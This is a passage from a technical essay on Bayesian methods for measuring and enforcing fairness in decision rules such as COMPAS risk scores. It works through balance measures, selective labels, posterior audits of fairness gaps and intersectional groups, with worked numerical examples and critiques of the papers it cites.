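If both groups are equally common in both classes, the deviation is the sum of the two gaps and cannot exceed 2. In ProPublica's counts for black and white defendants, the COMPAS flags have a deviation of 0.39, of which 0.18 comes from reoffenders and 0.21 from non-reoffenders.

The factor $q_y(1-q_y)$ makes the measure insensitive to how small minorities are treated. If a group makes up 1% of a class, a gap of 0.5 between its flag rate and everyone else's adds only 0.02 to the deviation. A decision maker who cares about such a group would have to remove this factor or add a separate condition.

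The power $p$ determines how much the measure penalises a small chance of severe unfairness. With $p=1$, a 10% chance of a gap of 1 counts as much as a gap of 0.1 that is certain. With $p=2$, it counts ten times as much.

If a rule flags people at random with a probability equal to their score, decision and group are independent within each class exactly when the groups have equal average scores in that class. With more than two possible decisions, independence is a stronger condition, because it requires equal distributions within each class, not just equal averages. According to the project page, *Bayesian fairness*, the approach also works for most other standard definitions of fairness. One would replace $C_\theta(\pi)$ with another measure of disparity and average that instead.

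### Marginal balance

It would be easier to average the models under the belief $\beta$ first and then compute the rule's deviation once, using the single model $P_\beta = \int P_\theta\, d\beta(\theta)$. Dimitrakakis and colleagues call this marginal balance.

Suppose two models are equally likely. Under both, the groups are the same size and half of each group reoffends. The models differ only in how many reoffenders have a prior arrest.

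| Reoffenders with a prior arrest | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 70% |
| Averaged model | 60% | 60% |

A rule that flags everyone with a prior arrest has a gap among reoffenders of $+0.2$ under the first model and $-0.2$ under the second. The gap is zero under the averaged model, so the rule counts as perfectly balanced for reoffenders. But one of the two models is true, and under either one the groups' flag rates differ by 20 percentage points, which makes the expected absolute gap 0.2.

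Given what the decision maker knows, a reoffender in A and a reoffender in B have the same 60% chance of a flag. This supports using the averaged model if each person is considered separately. But the same model is true for everyone, so the errors don't cancel out over thousands of decisions. If the first model is true, reoffenders in A are flagged more often than those in B year after year. Anyone who cares about how the groups fare in the end therefore has a reason to prefer the expected absolute gap.

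Averaging can also create a gap where no model has one. Suppose a rule flags 80% of reoffenders in both groups under one model and 40% in both under another, so it is balanced among reoffenders either way. The groups are the same size under both models. But A's base rate is 60% under the first model and 20% under the second, and B's is 20% and 60%. Most of A's reoffenders in the averaged model then come from the first model, and most of B's from the second. The averaged flag rates are

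$$\frac{0.6(0.8)+0.2(0.4)}{0.8} = 0.70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2(0.8)+0.6(0.4)}{0.8} = 0.50.$$

*Subjective Fairness* makes the same point about calibration, which can hold under every possible model and still fail once the decision maker averages them.

A drawback of Bayesian balance is that it counts uncertainty as unfairness. If the posterior for a gap is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected absolute gap is 0.08, even if the rule is exactly balanced. This gives the decision maker a reason to rely less on features whose distribution in some group is poorly known, as it is when the group is small. In the Adult income data, O'Neill and Costello sorted people into sets with identical recorded features, and 37% of non-white people were in sets of at most 25, compared with 9% of white people.

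The example with prior arrests also shows how $\lambda$ and $p$ work together. Suppose 40% of non-reoffenders have a prior arrest in both groups, and let $w$ be the difference in flag probability between people with and without one. At $w=1$ the rule flags exactly the people with a prior arrest, and at $w=0$ it ignores arrests. Its accuracy is $0.5+0.1w$ and its expected deviation for $p=1$ is $0.2w$. Both change in proportion to $w$, so the best rule jumps from one extreme to the other. It uses arrests fully if $\lambda$ is below 1/3 and ignores them if $\lambda$ is above 1/3. For $p=2$ the deviation is $0.01w^2$, and the best choice is

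$$w = \frac{5(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}, \quad \text{up to a maximum of } 1.$$

Here the rule uses arrests fully until $\lambda$ reaches 5/6, then gradually stops using them. At $\lambda=0.9$, it could flag a random 56% of people with a prior arrest and nobody else. A decision maker who used the averaged model would flag everyone with a prior arrest at any $\lambda$ below 1, because that model has no gap to reduce by giving up accuracy.

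### Exact balance under every model

A cautious decision maker might want a rule that is exactly balanced under every possible model. A rule that flags everyone with the same probability, whatever their features, always satisfies this requirement. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that it can be the only rule that does, even when each model alone would allow an informative one.

For an example, suppose the features have four possible values, and each is equally common among reoffenders as a whole. Both groups are equally common among them. There are three possible models, which differ in how A's reoffenders deviate from the overall shares of 1/4:

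| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $+e$ | $-e$ | $-e$ | $+e$ |
| Model 2 | $-e$ | $+e$ | $-e$ | $+e$ |
| Model 3 | $+e$ | $+e$ | $-e$ | $-e$ |

B's reoffenders deviate by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_4$ be the probabilities of a flag for the four values. The rule is balanced among reoffenders if these probabilities, multiplied by a model's deviations, add up to zero. The three models therefore require

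$$\pi_1+\pi_4=\pi_2+\pi_3, \qquad \pi_2+\pi_4=\pi_1+\pi_3, \qquad \pi_1+\pi_2=\pi_3+\pi_4.$$

Adding the first two equations gives $\pi_3=\pi_4$. The first then gives $\pi_1=\pi_2$, and the third makes all four equal. But for any two of the models, some informative rule is balanced under both. Flagging values 1 and 2 is balanced under models 1 and 2, flagging 1 and 3 under models 1 and 3, and flagging 1 and 4 under models 2 and 3.

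The example in the paper's supplement is the same apart from some slips. It omits the fourth feature value, listing only three, each with a probability of 1/4. It also lists flag probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 as balanced under the first model, but they are balanced under the third, if people with the missing value never get a flag.

Requiring exact balance would let a very unlikely model rule out every useful decision. With $e=0.1$, a rule that flags values 1 and 2 would flag 70% of A's reoffenders and 30% of B's under model 3. If model 3 has a probability of only 2%, the expected gap is 0.008, which a decision maker could reasonably accept. If model 3 is more likely, the decision maker could halve the gap by flagging values 1 and 2 with a probability of 75% and the others with 25%. This is what Dimitrakakis and colleagues mean when they say that greater uncertainty calls for a more random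 rule.

They give as a reason for building on balance instead of calibration that a constant rule is balanced whatever the true model is, so a decision maker who knows nothing about the model can still satisfy the condition. No rule guarantees calibration without such knowledge. People flagged at random reoffend at their group's base rate, so a flag indicates different risks in groups with different base rates. But this is a weak argument for balance as a standard of fairness, since the rule that is always available ignores everything about the person.

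### From the belief to the true model

A low expected deviation is worth little if the belief is badly wrong. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore call a belief $(\epsilon,\delta)$-accurate if it gives a probability of at least $1-\delta$ to models that are close to the true one. "Close" means that the share of people with each feature value differs from the true share by at most $\epsilon$, both within each outcome class and within each group in that class. Their theorem says that a rule with a deviation of at most $\alpha$ under such a belief, in either the Bayesian or the marginal sense with $p=1$, has a true deviation of at most

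$$\alpha + 2\,n_D\,n_G\,n_Y\,(\epsilon+\delta),$$

where $n_D$, $n_G$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of possible decisions, groups and outcomes.

With two of each, the added term is $16(\epsilon+\delta)$. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, the term is 0.32, not much less than the 0.39 of the COMPAS flags. With 12 groups, as in the COMPAS experiment described below, the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ give 1.92, which is close to the maximum possible deviation of 2.

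As stated, the theorem is also false when there are many feature values. In one counterexample, there are 1,000 possible values and two groups, A and B, that are equally common in each class. The decision maker is certain that both groups are spread evenly over all the values, so that each value has a share of 0.001 in each group. In truth, A is spread evenly over the first 500 values and B over the other 500, with a share of 0.002 for each value. No share is off by more than 0.001, so the theorem implies a deviation of at most 0.016 for any rule that is balanced under the belief. Flagging everyone with one of the first 500 values is such a rule, but it flags everyone in A and nobody in B, a deviation of 2. The proof does not account for small errors adding up across feature values. For Bayesian balance with two groups, the bound does hold if $\epsilon$ limits the total of these errors instead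 of each one. It also remains true that as data accumulate and the belief settles on the true model, a rule that is balanced under the belief becomes balanced in fact.

### The algorithm and its tests

To find a good rule, Dimitrakakis and colleagues use gradient ascent, which improves a rule in many small steps. They draw 16 models from the posterior. At each step they take one of these models, work out how the objective under that model would change with each probability $\pi(d \mid x)$, and adjust the probabilities slightly in the direction of improvement. Write $\Delta_\theta(x,y,g)$ for the square bracket in the definition of Bayesian balance and $c_\theta(d,y,g)$ for its sum over features, weighted by $\pi(d \mid x)$. With $p=2$, the fairness part of the step for $\pi(d \mid x)$ is proportional to

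$$-2\lambda \sum_{y,g} c_\theta(d,y,g)\,\Delta_\theta(x,y,g).$$

If the rule flags A's reoffenders too often under the drawn model, the step lowers the probability of a flag for features unusually common among those reoffenders and raises it for features unusually rare among them. The utility part moves the rule towards accurate decisions. For the marginal rule, the same procedure uses the averaged model at every step.

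Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that 16 models were enough for stable results, but a sample that small can easily miss unlikely models. A model with a probability of 2% is missing from 16 draws 72% of the time. With a single draw, the method approximates Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random and acts as if it were true.

The first experiment used artificial data with eight feature values, two groups, two outcomes and two decisions. The decision maker considered eight models, all equally likely at the start, one of which was true. The rules learned from 100 observations, and the results are averages over 10 runs. Both rules reached the same utility, but the Bayesian rule had smaller fairness violations, and its advantage grew with $\lambda$. In some cases the marginal rule got worse with the first observations before it caught up. After 100 observations, the belief put almost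 all its probability on the true model, so the two rules differed little. The setup was easier than a real one, where the true model may not be among those considered.

At $\lambda=1$, where only fairness matters, a constant rule is perfectly fair and requires no data. The Bayesian rule tends towards a constant rule because few other rules are balanced under many models at once. The marginal rule has to be balanced under only one model, and many informative rules meet that condition. These rules can be far from balanced under the true model. Part of the Bayesian advantage at high $\lambda$ therefore comes from using the features less.

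For the second experiment, Dimitrakakis and colleagues used ProPublica's COMPAS data, with 6,000 people for training and the remaining 1,214 for testing. They reduced age and criminal history to 141 combinations of features, and sex and race to 12 groups. At $\lambda=0$ the two rules performed equally well, because expected utility under the belief is the same as utility under the averaged model, and the methods differ only in how they treat fairness. When $\lambda$ was above zero, the Bayesian rule did better.

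The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper presents its results as curves, without a table of numbers. The measured violations are also noisy, since there are 3,384 combinations of features, group and outcome, nearly three times the number of people in the test set. Dimitrakakis and colleagues warn that this set is small and that measuring fairness against it is problematic. The prior also matters, because it has the same effect as adding half a person to each of the 141 feature combinations in every group, or about 70 people per group. The data contain very few Asian and Native American defendants, so for them the model mostly reflects the prior.

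An earlier demonstration in *Subjective Fairness* used 100 artificial observations and four possible values each for features, outcomes, groups and decisions. Both rules traded utility for fairness, and the one based on the full posterior was only slightly better.

### Later Bayesian methods

The experiments used small discrete models because their posteriors have exact formulas. In 2023, Athanasopoulos, Belfrage and colleagues extended the method to continuous features in *Approximate Inference for the Bayesian Fairness Framework*. They replaced the posterior with the bootstrap, drawing new datasets of the same size from the original data with replacement and fitting a model to each. They used the spread of the fitted models to represent the decision maker's uncertainty. They again used 16 models and the COMPAS data, but repeated the experiment 50 times with different random splits.

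The Bayesian rules did better than the marginal rule on both fairness and the overall objective, and their results varied less between runs. With continuous features, the advantage was clearest when there were few training cases, as one would expect if it comes from accounting for uncertainty. With discrete features, it stayed about the same up to the full 6,000 cases, probably because 6,000 people spread over thousands of combinations of features still leave a great deal unknown. The bootstrap gave results close to those of the exact posterior, which makes it useful for models too complex for exact formulas. These repeated runs are better evidence than the single split in the 2019 paper, though both used the same dataset and came from teams that included Dimitrakakis.

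Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, apply similar ideas to a different choice. An organisation has several finished classifiers and wants to find the best one while using them on real cases. The value of a classifier is

$$\rho - \lambda g - c,$$

where $\rho$ is its accuracy, $g$ its fairness gap and $c$ the cost of using it. The algorithm keeps a posterior for each classifier's accuracy and for its flag rate in each group. For every new case it draws one value from each posterior, computes the resulting values of the classifiers, and uses the one that comes out highest. This is Thompson sampling again. A classifier with few past cases has widely varying draws, so the algorithm keeps trying it until its quality is clear.

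Kher and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, with ordinary classifiers, language models and human annotators as the candidates. They measured regret, the average shortfall from the best candidate. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in 12 of the 14 comparisons where only accuracy or only fairness counted. With 56 language models that flag toxic comments, its regret was 1.9% for accuracy and 0.5% for fairness, compared with 16.7% and 12.9% for using the models in turn. These tests measured the fairness gap as the departure from statistical parity. For equalized odds, the algorithm would need separate posteriors for each outcome class and could update them only after the outcomes were known.

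One case where the algorithm did poorly shows how uncertainty can look like unfairness. The algorithm starts with flat priors, so an untested classifier begins with an apparent gap of 1/3, the average absolute difference between two random draws from a flat prior. In a task with 28 occupations, where the gap is half the total difference between the predictions for women and men, the starting value is about 0.49. Kher and colleagues report that this made the algorithm try the fairest language model too rarely, and a simpler method did better when fairness had a large weight.

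*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, published in 2026, uses posteriors earlier, to decide how strict a fairness limit to set. If the posterior for a model's unfairness is narrow under a given limit, the analyst can be confident of achieving the intended level, but if it is wide, the data may not support that limit.

O'Neill and Costello's "Fair Bayesian" classifier is an alternative to random decisions. It treats people with identical recorded features identically and forms a posterior for the outcome rate in each such set and in the larger groups that contain it. It predicts an outcome only if the prediction is statistically consistent with these posteriors. Suppose 50 of 100 people with identical features reoffended. Predicting that all or none of them will reoffend contradicts the evidence, so the classifier makes no prediction. On COMPAS and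 two other datasets, it was more accurate than the standard models on the cases it predicted. The classifier isn't designed to achieve balance, and someone still has to decide the cases it leaves open. But it avoids giving two defendants with the same record different decisions by chance, which Bayesian balance can do and many people would object to.

### When decisions determine which outcomes are seen

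In Kher and colleagues' setting, the true outcome eventually becomes known, whatever the classifier predicted, but courts and banks often don't learn it. A defendant in jail can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble, and someone who is refused a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

Suppose a court detains every defendant with a prior arrest and releases everyone else. In one group, 100 defendants have a prior arrest and 100 don't, and 20 of those released reoffend. Let $r$ be the unknown share of the detained defendants who would have reoffended. The rule's true positive rate in this group is

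$$\frac{100r}{100r+20}.$$

It is 50% if $r$ is 0.2 and 80% if $r$ is 0.8. More years of data under the same rule would not narrow this range, because the rule detains everyone with a prior arrest. A Bayesian can still compute an expected deviation from balance, but the assumptions about the detained defendants come entirely from the prior and from inferences based on other people.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tried a version of this with the COMPAS data, in which the decision maker saw a person's outcome and group only after deciding to release them. The marginal rule's performance deteriorated, while the Bayesian rule's remained stable. The Bayesian rule did better even at $\lambda=0$, which they take as evidence that modelling uncertainty also helps utility. That explanation is incomplete, since both methods have the same objective when fairness has no weight. More probably, the 16 random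 models made the Bayesian rule vary more from step to step, so that it released a wider range of people and yielded more data about them.

Ideally a decision maker would plan ahead and sometimes accept a worse decision now to get better information later. The paper gives the equation for this, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the experiment optimises only the current step.

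Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, explain why rules without randomness learn badly in this situation. If a bank's original rule rejects applicants who would be profitable, those applicants never appear in the repayment data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a new rule can then be the best possible on the collected data and still reject the same people, because the data don't show the lost profit. They propose leaving acceptance partly to chance, so that the bank gets some data on every kind of applicant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a model with a single parameter accepts only people with a certain feature. All of them turn out to be positive, and retraining on them pushes the parameter to the largest value allowed.

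Fairness measures can fail completely on such data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the gap in true positive rates among accepted people is always zero. All the creditworthy people in this set were accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group. A bank could turn down nearly all creditworthy applicants from one group and still pass the test. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) warned that enforcing fairness only on the collected data can produce classifiers that badly violate it in the whole population.

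A bank can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in these then distort the measured gap. If the measure is the difference between two groups' repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the groups' rejection rates and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_0$ the average errors of the predictions for rejected people. If the predictions are 10 percentage points too high for both groups, and the bank rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the measured gap is off by 4 points. Equally good predictions for both groups are therefore not enough when the rejection rates differ.

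Their algorithm, SELLF, predicts the missing outcomes and gives more weight in training to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. It also makes the decision rule less likely to reject kinds of people it has rarely accepted, because the predictions for them are least reliable. They tested it in a simulated lending market in which a person's credit score rises after repaying a loan and falls after a default. The aim was to keep the gap in true positive rates below 0.05.

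| Method | True gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores fairness | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, using accepted people's outcomes | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR, with access to all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

POCAR is designed to limit unfairness, but when it was given only the accepted people's outcomes, it behaved almost exactly like a method that ignores fairness, because the gap it was meant to reduce was always zero. SELLF kept the gap within the limit but lost about a quarter of the reward. In a simulated school admission task that compared the groups' qualification rates, no method got the gap below 0.05, although SELLF again had one of the smallest. These simulations make simple assumptions about how people respond to decisions, so we can learn little about real lenders from the exact figures.

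The method also assumes that everyone who might be rejected has had some chance of acceptance in the past. A bank can meet this condition by making a few risky loans, but a court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous, putting other people at risk. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that learning by trial may not be feasible when decisions have such serious consequences, and suggest adapting the method to historical records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the related question of what can be inferred from selectively recorded outcomes about the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy.

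## Bayesian and frequentist judgments of a fairness gap

Bayesian balance is a way to choose a decision rule. Someone who already has a score and wants to know whether it is fair enough to use can more simply compute a posterior for the balance gap. This requires the same data as an ordinary test of the gap, plus a prior. The posterior gives a probability for any statement about the gap's size, such as that it exceeds 0.05.

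If the prior and the sampling error are both normal, the calculation is short. Let $d$ be the observed gap and SE its standard error, and let the prior for the true gap be centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The posterior is then normal, with

$$\text{mean} = w\,d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \mathrm{SE}\sqrt{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}.$$

The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the data are precise and close to 0 when they are noisy, so a noisy estimate shrinks most of the way to zero.

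The posterior for an error rate can be computed without a normal approximation. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) start from a flat prior for each group's rate. If a rule flags $k$ of a group's $n$ people in a class, the posterior for that flag rate is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. A computer draws one value from each group's posterior, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this many times. The share of differences above 0.05 estimates the probability that the gap exceeds 0.05. For the COMPAS flags among reoffenders, the simulated differences give a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.23, which matches the confidence interval because the prior is flat and there are thousands of defendants.

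### A gap of 0.08 in a small group

Suppose an auditor compares the average scores of positives in two groups, with 400 people in one and only 20 in the other. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the observed gap is 0.08. Its standard error is

$$0.2\sqrt{\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.046,$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.17. It includes zero, and a conventional test would not reject balance (p = 0.08). But it also includes gaps twice as large as the observed one.

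Now suppose that, before seeing the data, the auditor thinks large gaps are unlikely and uses a prior with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight $w$ is 0.54. The posterior has a mean of 0.043 and a standard deviation of 0.034, which puts a probability of 90% on a gap above zero and 42% on a gap above 0.05. Under the prior alone, a gap above 0.05 had a probability of 16%. Other priors give other answers:

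| Standard deviation of prior | Posterior mean | Gap above 0 | Gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 76% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 90% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 94% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 0.076 | 96% | 72% |
| Flat | 0.080 | 96% | 74% |

Once the prior's standard deviation reaches 0.05, widening the prior further barely changes the probability that the gap is above zero. It has a much larger effect on the probability that the gap is above 0.05, which usually matters more for a decision.

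An institution can use a probability like 42% directly to decide whether to repair the score. Repair is worthwhile if 0.42 times the harm of ignoring an excessive gap is more than 0.58 times the cost of a needless repair, which means the harm must be more than about 1.4 times the cost. A confidence interval can't be used this way, because it assigns no probability to any particular range of gaps. The 42% can also be interpreted as a frequency. If an auditor examined many scores whose true gaps varied as the prior describes, 42% of those with an observed gap of 0.08 and this standard error would have a true gap above 0.05.

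Frequentists can also test against a tolerance instead of zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes merely detectable disparities from unacceptable ones, and tests whether a gap in a direction fixed in advance exceeds an allowed limit. With a limit of 0.05, an ordinary one-sided test of the observed gap gives a p-value of 0.26, so the auditor can't certify a violation. The opposite test, for whether the gap is below 0.05, gives a p-value of 0.74, so the auditor can't certify compliance either. The p-value of 0.26 is the chance of observing a gap at least this large if the true gap were exactly 0.05. It also equals the posterior probability, under a flat prior, that the gap is below 0.05, so reading it as the probability of compliance implicitly assumes that prior.

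### Models that miss their fairness target

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, which Francesca Panero, Ernst Wit and Marco Scutari published in September 2026, applies both approaches to models trained under a fairness limit. Their measure is closer to statistical parity than to balance, since it doesn't compare people with the same outcome. For linear regression, they first remove from the ordinary features everything that race, sex and age can predict linearly. The prediction then has two parts, one from the sensitive attributes and one from what remains of the other features, and unfairness is the share of the variance that comes from the sensitive attributes:

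$$R_S^2 = \frac{\text{variance from sensitive attributes}}{\text{variance from sensitive attributes} + \text{variance from other features}} \le r.$$

At $r=0$, the prediction is uncorrelated with the sensitive attributes. This is equivalent to statistical parity if all the features are normally distributed, and is a weaker condition otherwise. For yes-or-no outcomes, a related measure is used, based on how much the sensitive attributes improve the model's fit.

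The Bayesian version puts a prior centred on zero on the coefficients of the sensitive attributes and narrows it until the point estimates meet the limit $r$. Panero and colleagues then draw 200 sets of coefficients from the posterior and compute the unfairness of each. In simulations with 100 or 500 people, unfairness exceeded $r$ with posterior probability above one half. When the sensitive attributes were more strongly correlated with the other features, some of the posterior probability lay on values 50% above $r$.

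They attribute the excess to the measure's dependence on squared coefficients. A coefficient that is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 averages 0.10, but its square averages 0.0125, not 0.0100, which is why the average is too high. Geometry explains why more than half of the draws exceed the target. If we treat the coefficients of the other features as known, the sensitive coefficients that meet the target form a ball-like region, and the fitted model lies on its surface because the limit stopped it there. Such a region can't contain more than half of a symmetric cloud of points centred on its surface.

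The frequentist version uses the bootstrap at two levels. It draws a new dataset from the original one and splits it into training and validation parts. Then it resamples the training part many times, fits a model to each sample and measures that model's unfairness on the validation part. The results show how unfairness would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure on new data. The unfairness values were also centred close to the target, with part of the distribution above it.

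An analyst who uses the bootstrap to avoid choosing priors must still choose a variant, and that choice affects the intervals for the coefficients. In linear regression, 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true coefficients only 89% to 94% of the time, and a double bootstrap that corrects for bias did better. In logistic regression, the double bootstrap's intervals contained them only 90% to 93% of the time, while the ordinary bootstrap's did so about 95% of the time. A third variant, which resamples the errors of a linear regression, gave intervals about 20 times too long.

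Panero and colleagues also used two real datasets. One covered 20,800 law students, whose college grades they predicted, and the other covered 5,855 COMPAS defendants. The law school intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models fitted to neighbouring fairness targets. For COMPAS, models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 had overlapping intervals, even though their point estimates were far apart. In both datasets, the posterior unfairness was again slightly above the target. They advise aiming below the legal limit, by an amount that depends on the data, so that unfairness is unlikely to exceed the limit.

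They recommend the bootstrap for a regulator who asks whether a training procedure usually produces compliant models, and the posterior for an analyst who asks whether this particular model complies. I agree about the regulator. But in the linear case, an institution uses a single set of coefficients, and that set meets the target exactly in the data. The posterior describes uncertainty about the coefficients one would find with unlimited data, so it isn't quite the probability that the model in use breaks the limit. A balance gap doesn't have this problem because it depends on the outcomes of people outside the sample, which remain uncertain even when the score is fixed.

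### Groups defined by several attributes

Posteriors are most useful for small groups, and groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. In the Adult income data, the smaller group by sex has 9,216 people. Dividing by nationality as well leaves 963 in the smallest group, and adding race leaves five. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) studies such combinations because discrimination against black women, for example, can differ from any seen among women or black people as a whole.

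Foulds and colleagues mainly use differential fairness, a version of statistical parity that limits ratios, as Morgan and Pass's condition does. For every decision, the shares of any two groups receiving it may differ by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. With raw counts, $\epsilon$ is again infinite if nobody in a single group received some decision. They avoid this with a hierarchical model. A logistic regression predicts each group's rate from its attributes, such as female and black, and the group's actual rate can deviate from this prediction. The model estimates from the data how large such deviations usually are. This approach is called partial pooling because the estimates for small groups also use data from larger groups that share some of their attributes.

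The same idea works for average scores. Suppose a regression predicts an average score of 0.45 for some group, true averages usually differ from such predictions by about 0.05, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If five members of the group average 0.60, their own data get a weight of 24% and the estimate is 0.49. If 500 members average 0.60, the weight is 97% and the estimate is 0.595.

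To test the models with little data, Foulds and colleagues fitted them to 1% of each dataset and compared the resulting $\epsilon$ with a consensus of all models on the full data. On the Adult data, the estimates from raw counts were off by 2.1 on average and those from the hierarchical model by 0.34. The hierarchical model's advantage was smaller on COMPAS, where the average errors were 0.54 for raw counts and 0.39 for the hierarchical model. An ordinary Bayesian logistic regression had a lower average error than both on COMPAS, at 0.21.

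The hierarchical model's estimate of unfairness, $\epsilon$, was around 0.5 higher for COMPAS's labels than for the reoffending data, with a 50% probability that the increase was between 0.35 and 0.65. For comparison, the "80% rule" that US authorities use as evidence of disparate impact corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 0.22.

Because $\epsilon$ depends on the most extreme pair of groups, uncertainty tends to inflate it. Random errors make some rates too high and others too low, and the largest ratio tends to pair a rate that is too high with one that is too low. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the median of the posterior for $\epsilon$ was sometimes far from the truth. Averaging the rates over the posterior and then computing $\epsilon$ once was more accurate, so an auditor who wants one good estimate of a disparity may prefer the averaged rates. Someone choosing a rule, however,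 has to care about the gap under whichever model is true, and computing the gap on the averaged model could hide unfairness, as it could in Bayesian balance.

The regression used in partial pooling adds up separate effects of race and sex, but researchers study intersecting groups because those effects may not add up. If a score treats one small group unusually badly, the model attributes much of the difference to chance until there are enough data. Foulds and colleagues let the data override the regression, but a group of five people provides too little data to do so. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also addresses very small groups, and combines a Bayesian model with mathematical limits on sampling error.

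### People whose outcomes are unknown

Ji and colleagues estimate the gap more precisely by including data on people whose scores are known but whose outcomes aren't. Without that data, estimating a gap of five percentage points in true positive rates to within one point took at least 96,000 known outcomes in one of their simulations.

Their method uses the few known outcomes to fit a calibration curve $f_g(s)$ for each group, which gives the probability that someone in group $g$ with score $s$ is positive. Each curve has three parameters, and the groups' parameters share a prior. Each person whose outcome is unknown then counts as positive with probability $f_g(s)$ and negative otherwise. Repeating this for many curves drawn from the posterior gives a posterior for the gap.

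They tested the method on error rates and accuracy but say that it extends to balance. The average score of the positives would be

$$m_{1,g} = \frac{E[S\,f_g(S) \mid G=g]}{E[f_g(S) \mid G=g]}.$$

For group A in the two-value example, where the scores are already calibrated, this is $0.34/0.50=0.68$. The result equals the average found earlier, but the calculation doesn't use anyone's individual outcome.

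The improvement can be large. The figures below are average errors, in percentage points, in estimates of the gaps between groups for a logistic regression. Ji and colleagues treated the gap in the full test data as the true gap.

| Gap | Known outcomes | Raw rates | Flat-prior posterior | With unlabelled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, income by sex | 10 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy, COMPAS by race | 10 | 31.7 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
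| True positive rate, income by sex | 200 | 15.8 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| True positive rate, COMPAS by sex | 200 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 |

With 200 known outcomes, a flat prior on its own helped only a little, and in some other tests it made the estimates slightly worse. Nearly all the gain came from the unlabelled people and from the assumption that a smooth curve describes their outcomes. But as the number of known outcomes grew, the method's 95% intervals became overconfident, probably because the true relation between scores and outcomes doesn't follow the assumed curve exactly. Ji and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated gap is at most the sum of the average errors in the two groups' curves.

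The method also assumes that the people with known outcomes are a random sample. In bail decisions, outcomes are known only for the defendants whom judges released, so a curve learned from them may be wrong for those in jail.

### Comparing and ranking decision makers

Choosing between two algorithms requires weighing accuracy and fairness together. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023; published as *Uncertainty Matters*, 2024), Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues compute a joint posterior for both. For each group, they count true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and put a flat prior on the four proportions. Each draw from the posterior gives an accuracy and a gap in true positive rates for each algorithm. They treat differences of up to 0.01 in both measures as negligible, a range they call the region of practical equivalence.

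On the Adult data, two algorithms had the same accuracy of 0.805, with fairness gaps of 0.05 and 0.14. The probability that the first was both fairer and more accurate was only 0.30. Barrainkua and colleagues present this as a warning about point estimates, which make the first algorithm seem clearly preferable, but the uncertainty is almost entirely about accuracy. The probability that the first algorithm was fairer but less accurate was 0.69, so the total probability that it was fairer was about 0.99.

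Their German credit results are harder to interpret. One algorithm had higher accuracy than another (0.71 against 0.61) and a smaller fairness gap (0.11 against 0.15), yet the posterior gave it a lower probability of being better on both measures (0.144 against 0.322). A flat prior shouldn't reverse this comparison, so perhaps the posterior came from a different split of the data than the reported averages. In another comparison, the printed probabilities add up to 1.11, so at least one must be wrong.

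They offer a useful correction for correlation between cross-validation results. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results from $K$ folds, they divide the counts by $1+(K-1)\rho$. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, a dataset of 1,000 people counts as about 526 independent ones. They estimate a separate correlation for each algorithm, because some are more sensitive to changes in the training data. In 10,000 different splits of the German data, this improved coverage most for the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, whose results varied the most. The test shows that the posterior covers the variation from splitting the same 1,000 people differently, but it doesn't show that the posterior covers the true value for new applicants.

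Duong and Conrad (2024), in *(Un)certainty of (Un)fairness*, rank decision makers by the size of a disparity and by how certain it is. One company hires three of three yellow applicants and none of three blue ones. Another hires one of one and none of one. Both have a disparity of 100%, but the second could easily be a coincidence, so Duong and Conrad rank the second company higher. They measure uncertainty by the average variance of the two groups' posteriors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The utility of a decision maker with disparity $\delta$ and uncertainty $v$ is its distance from the worst case, certain and total unfairness, minus its distance from certain fairness:

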